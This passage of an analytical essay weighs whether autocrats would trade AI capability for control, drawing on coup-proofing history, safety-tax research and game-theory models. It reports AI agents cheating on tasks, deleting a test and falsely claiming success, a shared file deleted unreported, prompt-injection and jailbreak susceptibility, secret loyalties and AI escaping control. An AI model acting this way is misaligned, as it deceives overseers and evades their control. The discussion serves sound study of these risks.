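But a ruler has less reason to hoard AI than tanks. A tank that Syria sent to fight Israel could not guard Damascus at the same time and might never come back. A ruler can give a model to the army and still have it in the palace, although the army and the palace would compete for computing power. He could also run the model on his own servers and let the army use it over a network, then cut off any unit that rebelled. That would be a better safeguard than he has with a tank division. But units at the front need systems that still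 work when the enemy jams their communications, so the army would want its own copies. Officers could then try to alter those copies without the ruler's knowledge.

The military precedent therefore probably overstates how much an autocrat would lose by restricting AI to people he trusts. Scientists and economic planners could use the best model over a network at little risk to him. He would lose performance mostly in weapons and other systems that have to work without a connection.

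### Harari's warning to dictators

Harari has made the best-known argument that autocrats should fear AI. In a *Noema* magazine interview, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he says that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, while generals, governors or relatives overthrew or controlled dozens of them. An autocrat's greatest fear is a subordinate who becomes more powerful than he is. Harari thinks AI could become one, and advises rulers such as Vladimir Putin not to rush to adopt it.

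Harari also argues that autocracies are easier for an AI system to capture than democracies. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says an AI system that learned to manipulate an American president would still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. In a highly centralised state, it would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual".

Harari's history is broadly right for modern autocrats too. According to figures Mattingly cites, coups have ended more autocratic regimes than popular revolts have, though revolts are more common than Harari suggests.

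The step from generals to AI is weaker. Roman generals wanted power, and Harari does not show that an AI adviser would seek it. He argues that AI is an agent because it makes decisions, whereas earlier technologies were tools, but a system can make many decisions without trying to rule. His best evidence is a case in which algorithms did harm without any ambition. Facebook set its algorithms to increase the time people spent on the site, and in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017 they did so partly by promoting hatred of the Rohingya minority, which contributed to massacres. This shows that owners can lose track of what their systems are doing, but not that a system could control a head of state.

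A ruler's paranoia could also protect him, because a suspicious ruler may be slow to depend on any adviser, human or artificial. Harari treats paranoia as a weakness that clever courtiers exploit, but he has also said that the only thing missing for such a takeover is for leaders to trust the algorithm enough.

Even if Harari is right, the danger he describes is closer to palace intrigue than to a military coup. He includes concubines and eunuchs, who commanded no troops, among the people who manipulated emperors. Cutting an AI adviser's computing power or keeping it away from weapons would do little to stop it from misleading the ruler. The ruler would do better to seek advice from several independent sources, much as Saddam and Asad had rival security agencies report to them separately. Two AI advisers based on the same model would not be independent, because they would probably make the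 same mistakes. The evidence on coup-proofed armies therefore has little relevance to this danger and more to AI systems that control weapons, police work or communications.

### An army without officers

Other researchers expect AI to free autocrats from depending on their subordinates. The political scientist Steven Feldstein lists three advantages of AI for autocratic leaders, and the first is that it "helps solve principal-agent loyalty problems" (the difficulty of relying on people who have aims of their own). Forethought takes this idea much further. "Today, even dictators rely on others to maintain their power," it writes, and those people can refuse an order or leak it. Nicolae Ceaușescu's secret police in Romania, for example, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers, according to Harari.

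Forethought thinks sufficiently advanced AI could replace soldiers, police and officials with systems that obey one person. Its April 2025 report concerns AI far more capable than anything then available, including robots that can do everything a soldier does. A ruler with an army of such robots would have no generals to fear. He could make the army as strong as he liked without endangering himself, so the loyalty–competence trade-off would disappear.

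If Forethought is right, autocrats should be willing to pay a great deal for controllability, because a robot army is worth having only if it is more obedient than the human army it replaces. But the prospect of replacing that army would also make them eager for capable AI, since weak systems could not replace anybody. Forethought also expects military competition and crises to push governments into deploying such systems before testing them properly.

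For now, autocrats need people to act on the information AI provides. Lian's *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026) argues that "seeing is not enforcing" and that a regime's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. In Iran, for example, the government installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women went on breaking it. When millions of people protested across all 31 provinces in January 2026, the regime relied on men who were willing to shoot. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute its survival to extreme violence, including the use of live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000.

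AI may also help a ruler control these enforcers. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, in the same issue of the *Journal of Democracy*, warns that autocrats will use AI to root out officials who delay, leak or refuse to cooperate. That seems plausible for everyday disobedience, which is common and leaves records. A search for coup plotters would be much less reliable because plotters are rare. In Anastasopoulos and Lian's example, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. A ruler who used such a system on his officers could purge thousands of loyal ones and still miss a plotter.

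The same arithmetic applies to AI systems that monitor other AI systems. If attempts to escape control are very rare, most alarms will be false, and the people who review them may stop paying attention. But unlike a secret policeman, reviewers can rerun the suspect system in the same situation to see what it does.

Lian and Forethought disagree less than they seem to, because Lian writes about regimes with human enforcers, while Forethought writes about a time when AI could replace them. During the transition, a ruler would have both problems. He would still need armed men, and they could see that he was preparing to replace them.

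A ruler who replaced his soldiers with AI would still depend on the people who build and maintain it, and he would have reason to fear them as he had feared his generals. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the people most likely to plant a secret loyalty, which makes a system appear to serve its owner while it actually serves someone else. Such a leader could have each generation of AI systems build the same loyalty into the next, until it reached the ruler's weapons.

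A ruler might still prefer engineers to soldiers, because he would need fewer of them. Saddam's tribe was too small to fill the lower ranks of a single division, but a team that supervised the training of an AI system might need only a few hundred members. A small tribe or family could supply that many people, but perhaps not people with the right skills. The ruler might then face the same trade-off between loyalty and competence as he does with an army, and have to choose between a cousin who can't tell whether the engineers have tampered with the system and an expert who can but isn't related to him.

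### Two dangers and the measures against them

A ruler could lose power because an AI system acted on its own or because an official turned the ruler's system against him. The second danger has a small precedent in China. In 2022, savers in Henan province wanted to travel to protest about failing rural banks. Local officials reportedly stopped them by turning their health codes red, although the codes were meant to control Covid. The officials used a national surveillance system for their own purposes and embarrassed the government in Beijing, though they were not trying to overthrow anyone.

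The table rates how well each precaution would work against each danger. Several of the precautions come from Forethought, which recommends them for democracies. The ratings are partly inferred from Forethought's analysis of how coups could happen.

| Precaution | If the system acts on its own | If an official misuses the system |
|---|---|---|
| Train it to obey whoever operates it | Helps, if the training works | Makes misuse easier |
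| Train it to obey only the ruler | Helps, if the training works | Helps, unless someone tampers with it or impersonates him |
| Require several officials to approve major orders | Helps only if the system can't act without approval | Helps, unless the officials conspire |
| Examine it for hidden aims | Helps | Helps against secret loyalties |
| Use systems from several developers | Helps, if their flaws differ | Helps against tampering by one developer |
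| Record and review how people use it | Helps little | Helps |
| Use a weaker system | Helps | Helps |

Using a weaker system helps against both dangers, but it sacrifices capability more directly than any other precaution. A ruler may choose it anyway if he doesn't know which danger he faces. If he does know, he could choose a precaution that sacrifices less. For instance, recording what officials do with a system makes it only slightly less useful.

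Some of Forethought's proposals would not suit an autocrat as they stand. Its report recommends that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. An autocrat would want that rule to apply to everyone except himself. Forethought also wants AI systems to follow the law, which could restrain a president but would do little to restrain a ruler who can change the law at will. He might instead train his systems to refuse any order that threatened his position.

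Such a rule would be hard to write because an order to move drones towards the capital could be part of a coup or a response to one. Similarly, a large exercise could be training or a pretext. A system that refused every suspicious order would sometimes refuse legitimate ones during a war. Forethought also warns that overly cautious rules could make AI systems much less productive.

Checking an AI system for hidden aims is also risky for a ruler who trusts few people. Forethought says auditors should see the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally its training code. Anyone with that much access would learn a good deal about how to tamper with the system unnoticed. The ruler could appoint a second team to watch the auditors, as Saddam created the Special Republican Guard partly to watch the Republican Guard, but each new team would need access too.

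An AI system that disobeys because an engineer gave it a secret loyalty may look exactly like one that disobeys because its training went wrong. A ruler who assumes sabotage may arrest the only people who could repair the system, while one who assumes a fault may leave the saboteur in his job. Autocrats will probably suspect sabotage first, because they have dealt with disloyal officials for centuries and have no experience with AI systems that disobey on their own.

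Both dangers could occur in the same coup. Forethought raises the possibility that plotters seize power with an AI system that only appears to obey them, and then lose power to the system. A ruler who plans to use AI against his own army has the same reason for caution.

### Which rulers would be afraid

Talmadge expects rulers to fear a coup when their political institutions are weak or when soldiers and rulers have clashed within living memory. The second condition gives rulers little reason to fear AI, since no AI system has ever overthrown a government. Every autocrat, however, knows of rulers who fell to coups. McMahon counts 471 coup attempts since 1950, more than half of them successful. A ruler who sees AI as one more piece of equipment will find no evidence against that view in his own country's history.

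Talmadge argues that a well-organised ruling party makes coups unlikely, and the Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949 without losing power in one. If rulers who fear their officers less also fear AI less, China's leaders should be less willing than most autocrats to give up capability for control. This is a serious problem for the argument from coup-proofed armies, because China is also the autocracy best placed to compete in AI. The rulers with the strongest habit of coup-proofing mostly govern countries that are unlikely to build the most advanced AI.

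There are two reasons to doubt that prediction. First, Xi has removed most of his senior commanders, officially in part for disloyalty, which a leader would not do if strong institutions had freed him from worry. Second, a ruling party prevents coups largely by giving ambitious people a share of power and a career. That may deter an official from turning an AI system against the leadership, but it does not make the system itself obedient. If Harari is right about concentrated power, a party leadership that decides collectively would be harder for an AI system to manipulate than a single ruler, though Xi has weakened that protection by concentrating power in himself.

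Losing control of an AI system may also be like a coup in that a ruler gets no second chance. Talmadge expects rulers to deal with coups first largely for this reason. Shulman argues that engineers usually learn from failures, but might never recover if an advanced AI system took over the servers and disabled the means of controlling it. A ruler who accepted this reasoning would take precautions against AI even though no government has yet fallen to it.

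It is hard to predict whether rulers will reason this way. Rulers do not always need evidence to fear a plot. Stalin killed much of his high command over one that probably never existed, though he at least knew what a military plot looked like. A failed attempt by an AI system could teach rulers about AI, as Nazim Kzar's failed plot in 1973 taught Iraq's leaders to keep more than one security agency, but only if they recognised the system's role and did not simply blame the engineers.

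## What control costs in AI systems

AI developers can measure the effect of control by copying a model, training one copy to be safer and giving both copies the same test. Historians cannot rerun a war to make the same comparison for a coup-proofed army. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning by comparing a model's reasoning performance before safety training, J(θ₀), with its performance afterwards, J(θ). The tax is J(θ₀) − J(θ) if performance falls and zero otherwise.

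In most experiments of this kind, researchers train models to refuse harmful requests from users. An autocrat would probably need to train a system in a similar way to make it refuse orders that threatened him.

### Early measurements

Amanda Askell and colleagues first studied the alignment tax in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They found that modest measures, such as showing a model examples of helpful and honest conversation, did not reduce large models' performance. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that training InstructGPT on human ratings made it worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. They recovered much of the loss by mixing some of the original training text into the new training.

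Later work by Lin and colleagues found similar losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that the best remedy Lin's team tried was model merging, which combines the internal numbers of different versions of a model, but it still left a slight loss.

### Safety training and reasoning

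OpenAI released the first large reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which greatly improves its results in mathematics and science.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how safety training affects three such models, which other teams had made from the same ordinary model, Qwen-32B-Instruct. The researchers trained each model for five rounds on 1,000 safety examples, using two datasets. One, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed line of thought and a flat refusal. The other, a sample from the existing SafeChain dataset, includes long reasoning before the response. The table gives the results for s1.1-32B, the model they studied most closely.

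| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The reasoning score averages results on two mathematics tests, AIME24 and MATH500, and on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. For the last column, the researchers asked each version 1,000 harmful questions and had another model judge the answers.

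DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it removed more reasoning ability than the reasoning training had added. Many owners would have done better to keep the original Qwen model, which scored 8 points higher and gave harmful answers to only one in six harmful questions. SafeChain did less damage, lowering reasoning by about a quarter of a point for each percentage point by which harmful answers fell, compared with half a point for DirectRefusal.

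The tax also varied between models. SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of a model trained on R1's output by 1 point and cut its harmful answers from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. It lowered the score of the third model, LIMO, by 8 points, while LIMO's harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training, but they tested only two small datasets, which is weak support for such a general claim. One of them, DirectRefusal, trains a model to think for only a few words, so the model should do badly afterwards on problems that need long reasoning. The other, SafeChain, lowered the model's AIME24 score by 10 points, which is three problems on a thirty-problem test. SafeChain's creators had earlier found that their data improved reasoning on some tests. DeepSeek also designed the last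 stage of R1's training to make the model more harmless while refining its reasoning.

The training cost very little time or money. DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight high-end Nvidia processors, and SafeChain took fifteen.

### Cheaper ways to train

SafeChain's examples came from a DeepSeek model, which may be why they did so little damage to the model trained on R1's output. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety examples disturb a model less when they resemble what it already writes. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* proposes a remedy based on a similar idea and reviews several others. One method, RPSA, freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning, so safety training changes only the rest. Another team got a better trade-off by using safety examples with shorter reasoning. If shorter reasoning does help, the problem with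 DirectRefusal may have been that every example contained the same formula, not that the formula was short.

*SAVeR²* describes a three-stage method meant to improve a model's safety without reducing its general ability. The developers first train the model to reason about safety, then select examples of moderate difficulty, and finally reward the model for answers that pass automatic checks.

Developers can also use more computing instead of giving up capability. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) uses an additional model to score both the reasoning and the final response in its training examples. Preparing the data therefore takes longer, but training takes about as long as with the standard method.

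*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, recommends that researchers measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other. It also discusses the "shallow alignment hypothesis", that some safety training changes a model's refusals more readily than its knowledge or reasoning. The evidence so far comes from selected models. If the hypothesis is correct, training a model to refuse should reduce its capability only slightly, but the refusals may also be easy to remove, which would be a serious weakness for a ruler whose officers had their own copies of the model.

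### When control makes a system more useful

A ruler wants an AI system to do the task he set, by means he would allow. This kind of control also tends to make the system more useful, because a system that takes forbidden shortcuts often fails to do the task.

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests how often AI agents cheat and covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

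OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian-language report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

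GPT-6.2 Astra is also one of the most capable models available. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. The model solved the exercise, the hardest of its kind that the institute had built. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict the model's use in cyberattacks, so the result reflects the model's capability rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it.

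The cheating rates matter more when a project depends on many tasks. Suppose a project needs twenty tasks, and the chance of cheating on each is the same as in Gray Swan's tests and independent of the others. GPT-6.2 Astra would complete the project without cheating about 85 per cent of the time, and Gemini 4 Neon about 19 per cent. Gemini 3.8 Flash would almost always cheat at least once.

Even rare failures can force the owner of an AI system to check its work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. In about 2 per cent of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent that had to convert a set of software tests deleted a test it could not convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. A user who can't tell which reports are false may have to check them all.

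Asking an AI system how it behaved is a poor substitute for checking. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that when asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The institute's staff read the records of its published tests by hand to make sure cheating has not inflated the scores, which slows their work.

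A reliable system saves its owner much of this effort, so in that respect control makes the system more useful. Similarly, McMahon's ruler can give more freedom to officers he trusts.

Gray Swan's results cannot show that making a model more controllable makes it more capable, because they compare models from different companies. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ in size, training data and intended purpose. OpenAI may also have more money and better researchers to devote to both reliability and capability. The training that discouraged cheating might even have made its model less capable than it would otherwise have been, and the comparison would not reveal that loss. Studies of coup-proofing have the same difficulty when they compare Israel's army with its neighbours' armies. To settle the question, a developer would have to train two versions of one model that differ only in the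 measures against cheating.

The results show that a highly capable system need not be hard to control in this sense. A ruler choosing among existing models could get a low rate of cheating without accepting a weak model.

### What censorship costs

Political control has a different purpose. A government censors a chatbot to limit what its subjects learn, but an outsider may still find the chatbot easy to turn against its owner. In 2025 NIST, the American standards agency, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. It also found that when attackers hid malicious instructions in the material an agent was working on, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents based on the American models. Some of the DeepSeek agents sent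 fraudulent emails or stole passwords in the simulation. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 for censorship by asking it in Mandarin to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics as social issues "in China", then repeating the requests without naming the country. Sometimes the service returned only an error message. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models deflected 23 per cent of political requests in Chinese, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English. A count of outright refusals would miss these deflections.

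The information often remains in the model. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested several Chinese models on 32 sensitive questions. GLM-Z1 answered all of them accurately and in detail in English, but in Chinese it refused to discuss Tiananmen, Hong Kong or censorship. DeepSeek answered in Chinese, but 78 per cent of its responses were propaganda and 34 per cent contained factual errors.

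Censorship makes a model less accurate about politics. This could harm the government too, if an official used the public version to prepare a briefing on Hong Kong. The government could avoid the problem by keeping an uncensored version for trusted officials, although it would then have to decide whom to trust.

It is much less clear that censorship makes a model worse at mathematics, programming or weapons design. No published study seems to have trained the same model with and without political censorship and compared its performance on unrelated work. GLM-Z1's English answers suggest that developers can suppress a subject in one language without removing the underlying knowledge. The damage to other skills is therefore probably small, but developers would have reason to be careful, because Huang and colleagues found that even 1,000 badly chosen examples can harm reasoning.

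Comparisons between countries don't settle whether censorship makes AI models less capable. CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI models, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the most capable models. Censorship might account for some of that gap, but so might a shortage of advanced processors. CAISI also found that another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, matched about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. Yet it reported that Moonshot's later Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, which in June 2026 had been the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) for cyberattacks. Chinese rules on political content have evidently not stopped the country's developers from rapidly improving their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, which has obvious military uses.

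### The Digital Dictator's Dilemma

Repression can also spoil the data AI learns from. The political scientist Eddie Yang called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in a 2023 paper. The original abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), describes it as a "repression-information trade-off". Yang later retitled the paper *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

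Autocrats had a version of this problem long before AI. If they punish criticism, people stop expressing it, and the government no longer knows how angry they are. Some regimes therefore run secret opinion polls or allow petitions.

Chinese platforms such as WeChat and Weibo adopted automated censorship when their users wrote too much for human reviewers to read (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). But the software learns to recognise dangerous speech from examples, and people who fear punishment supply few of them. In a crisis, people may suddenly say things that hardly appear in those examples, just when the government most needs to detect them.

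Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that AI censorship became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, explains that Yang tested this by scoring the political sensitivity of 10 million Weibo posts with a model that a Chinese social media company had used.

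Adding more censored posts to the training data barely improved the model, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, made it significantly more accurate. An autocracy can thus reduce the problem by training models on data from countries with free speech. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang 2023) goes further and argues that autocracies have an advantage over democracies, because they collect valuable data from democracies while democracies take in data tainted by repression.

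Unlike the safety tax, the dilemma comes from a ruler's control over his people, so he would face it even if his AI systems were perfectly obedient. Better training methods would do little to help, because people never wrote down the missing information. The dilemma harms only systems that depend on what people are willing to say, so it should hardly affect a model that designs missiles or proves theorems.

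Censorship software can be useful to a regime even when it makes mistakes. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) found a notable gap between automated and human censorship decisions in China, but concluded that the system's main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. Better data would not remove all the errors because, as Anastasopoulos and Lian point out, a regime still has to choose how readily its software flags people. A low threshold catches more opponents but also more harmless people, who may then turn against the government.

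Political control can even promote AI. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that local unrest in China led governments to buy more facial recognition technology, which reduced later unrest, and that this demand benefited AI innovation. People can hide their opinions from a censor more easily than they can hide their faces from a camera, which may be why repression spoils data about opinions but not the data used for facial recognition.

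### The size of the tax and how it may change

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, safety training lowered scores on individual reasoning tests by 1 to 43 percentage points. The largest drop came from a crude dataset, and researchers have since developed methods meant to avoid such damage. A competent developer could probably keep the loss to a few points, though this is inferred from a small number of studies, most of them about refusals. Safety training weakens reasoning and language skills such as translation, while censorship mainly reduces accuracy about politics.

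Evidence is mixed on whether the tax grows with capability. Askell and colleagues found that large models coped better than small ones with modest safety measures, but reasoning training seems to increase the tax. Of the three models Huang and colleagues studied, the better reasoners gave more harmful answers before safety training, so their developers had more to correct. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-4.6 became steadily less aligned as it reasoned longer.

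*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study of 32 models by Huawei researchers, ranks three reasoning models as the safest, two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Alibaba. The smaller OpenAI model, with 20 billion parameters, ranked first. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* found that other reasoning models, especially Microsoft's Phi-4 series, resisted attacks poorly. How a developer trains a model therefore seems to matter more than how well the model reasons. AISI similarly found no clear tendency for cheating to rise or fall with capability.

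The effort needed to check a system's work is more likely to grow than to shrink. AISI warns that a more capable model may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage, even if it cheats no more often. Its owner would then have to spend more time on checks or keep the system away from important tasks. AISI considers cheating especially dangerous in cyber operations and military decision-making. A ruler competing with other states would most want to use his best systems in these areas, where delays would also hurt him most.

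## Formal models of the ruler's choice and of AI races

Keeping a servant weak makes a ruler safer from that servant but more vulnerable to everyone else. Economists and political scientists have modeled this choice mathematically as games in which each player does what serves him best given what he expects the others to do. Two of these games lead to opposite conclusions about whether a frightened ruler wants able servants. Other models describe rivals who race to build a dangerous technology and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. No published model seems to combine a ruler's fear of his own servants with an AI race.

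### Why a ruler might hire a fool

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin tried to explain why dictators surround themselves with mediocre people. The vizier, historically a chief minister in many Muslim states, represents any close subordinate in their model. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, who is working on a related model, calls theirs the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

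The ruler moves first and chooses how competent his vizier will be. A strong or weak enemy then appears. The vizier judges the enemy's strength, more accurately if he is competent, and decides whether to serve the ruler or betray him. A ruler who survives a betrayal can punish the traitor.

An able vizier is more dangerous to a ruler because he can better judge when betrayal would succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all enemies are strong enough to win with the vizier's help and half are too weak. The vizier's payoff is 3 for joining a winner, −5 for joining a loser and 0 for staying loyal. If he cannot tell strong enemies from weak ones, betrayal would give him an average payoff of −1 (0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 5), so he stays loyal. An abler vizier with the same payoffs can tell them apart, and he betrays the ruler whenever the enemy is strong.

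Weak and vulnerable rulers have the most reason to choose fools as viziers, because many of their enemies are worth joining. A secure ruler has few such enemies, so even a very perceptive vizier would seldom gain by betraying him. As McMahon and Slantchev explain in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), a less competent vizier also costs less to keep loyal. Rulers avoid complete fools only because they would waste resources on enemies who pose little danger.

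One of the model's two creators later called it a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013) and compared it to the simple picture of the atom taught in high-school physics. Such a model shows roughly how something works but is a poor basis for precise forecasts.

Other models give different reasons for hiring incompetent subordinates. In a later paper, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression makes a dictator less likely to fall but worse off if he does, so he puts more emphasis on loyalty. He then has fewer competent people to stop him from making terrible decisions, such as Mao's Great Leap Forward. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, focuses on what subordinates could expect elsewhere. A competent official might do well under the next ruler, so he has less reason to protect the present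 one than an incompetent official who owes him everything.

A more capable AI system would probably share a capable vizier's advantage in judging opportunities, since it would be better at telling a real chance to escape control from a test. The fool's loyalty is a weaker parallel, because it depends on his fear of failure. If the vizier lost nothing when a betrayal failed, the fool in the example would gain 1.5 on average by betraying the ruler and would do so every time. A weak AI system that was indifferent to being shut down or retrained might likewise try to escape at every opportunity. Most of its attempts would presumably fail, so the ruler might still prefer it to a capable one, but he could not rely on it to be cautious.

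### Why a ruler might hire the ablest general

McMahon and Slantchev replace the vizier with a general who must fight. The ruler chooses the general's competence, his resources, and the social group he comes from, which determines how much he benefits from the present regime. The general then decides whether to attempt a coup. Whoever is in power afterwards faces the same outside enemy, such as a foreign state or a rebel movement.

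An army's strength is the general's competence multiplied by his resources. Its chance of beating an opponent is its strength divided by the two sides' combined strength, so an army of strength 3 beats an opponent of strength 1 three times out of four. The forces that protect the ruler from a coup have a strength of 1. Holding supreme power is worth 1 to the general, and losing to the enemy is worth 0.

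The table applies these rules with the values used to draw the graphs in McMahon's dissertation. Serving the ruler gives the general a quarter of what supreme power would, and attempting a coup reduces his payoff by 0.3.

| | Weak enemy (strength 1) | Strong enemy (strength 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Army the ruler would want if loyalty were certain | 3 | 4 |
| What a general with that army expects from loyalty | 0.19 | 0.13 |
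| What he expects from a coup | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Army the ruler gives him | 2.19 | 4 |
| Chance of beating the enemy | 69% | 50% |

When the enemy is weak, a general with an army of 3 would have a 75 per cent chance of overthrowing the ruler and the same chance of beating the enemy afterwards. That makes a coup worth the risk, so the ruler reduces the army to 2.19, the largest size that won't provoke one. When the enemy is strong, the general could overthrow the ruler more easily but would then have only an even chance of beating the enemy, so he stays loyal even though his army is almost twice as large.

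The ruler always hires the ablest general he can find. Fighting strength depends on competence and resources together, so a general half as competent needs twice the resources to reach the same strength. He would be as dangerous to the ruler and as useful against the enemy, but cost twice as much. A ruler who fears his general should therefore cut the general's resources rather than replace him with someone less able.

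If the ruler knows how strong the enemy is, he can always set the army at a safe size, and no coup occurs. A coup becomes possible when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. Suppose the ruler prepares for a strong enemy with an army of 4, and the enemy turns out to be weak. The general then has an 80 per cent chance of winning each fight, and he rebels. If the ruler instead chooses an army of 2.19 to avoid a coup, and the enemy is strong, the chance of beating it falls from 50 to 35 per cent. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups are caused by disagreement about the threat rather than by the threat itself. The general can't easily resolve the disagreement by reporting honestly, because the ruler knows that generals exaggerate threats to get bigger budgets.

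### Where the two models disagree

Competence means skill at judging the enemy in the vizier model and skill at beating him in the model of the general. McMahon and Slantchev object that if incompetence also makes defeat more likely, a ruler has much less reason to save money by hiring an incompetent vizier. An enemy can tempt a vizier to betray the ruler, since the vizier may profit by helping the enemy win, but he deters a general from seizing power, since the general would then have to defend the country himself.

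The models also differ in the tools they give the ruler. A general can do little without troops and fuel, so the ruler can keep a brilliant one harmless by rationing both. He cannot ration a vizier's judgement in the same way, because he hired the vizier for it. Choosing less competent servants is thus a remedy for rulers who cannot limit a servant's power without losing the benefit of his skill.

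By the same logic, McMahon and Slantchev accept an exception for military regimes, where the army controls its own budget and the officers in power cannot underfund it without weakening themselves. Those in power may have to replace dangerous officers with less competent ones. This might explain General Thieu's distrust of able officers in South Vietnam. The explanation is less convincing for Diem, who was a civilian, although American aid may have limited his control over what his army received.

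*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, by the political scientist Jack Paine, challenges the idea that a strong enemy keeps the army loyal. An army can abandon a ruler without a coup, by declining to defend him against an uprising or rebellion. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact and so have little reason to save the ruler. McMahon and Slantchev assume that a general who loses to the enemy is left with nothing. If he could keep his command under the new government, a strong enemy would do much less to keep him loyal. An AI system might have even less at stake than the general, because a conqueror could keep using it.

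If the general's model applies to AI, the ruler would choose a capable system under tight limits, whereas under the vizier's model the ruler would choose a weaker one. The limits work only if the system cannot get around them. A general in the model cannot raise his own troops, but a very capable AI system might break into other computers and take the processing power it was denied. Its capability would then bring it resources, and the ruler would face the same choice as with a vizier. Competence also costs nothing in the general's model, whereas a more capable AI system usually costs more to build or run, which gives the ruler a financial reason to choose a less capable one.

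### A worked example

The following example does not come from a published model. The ruler chooses only how competent a servant to have, and can lose power in two ways. The servant could be a general or an AI system.

Let *q* be the servant's competence, from 0 to 1. The risk that the servant betrays the ruler is *cq*, so *c* is the risk with the most competent servant. The risk that weakness costs the ruler his office is *t*(1 − *q*), so *t* is the risk with the least competent one. If the two dangers are independent, the ruler's chance of survival is

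(1 − *cq*) × (1 − *t*(1 − *q*)).

A little more competence makes betrayal likelier and defeat less likely. The two effects balance, and survival is highest, at

*q* = (*t* − *c*(1 − *t*)) ÷ (2*ct*),

or at 0 or 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range. The table shows the result when *c* is 0.4.

| Danger from weakness (*t*) | Best competence (*q*) | Risk of betrayal | Risk of falling through weakness | Chance of survival |
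|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 28% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 20% | 20% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 30% | 13% | 61% |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 37% | 5% | 60% |

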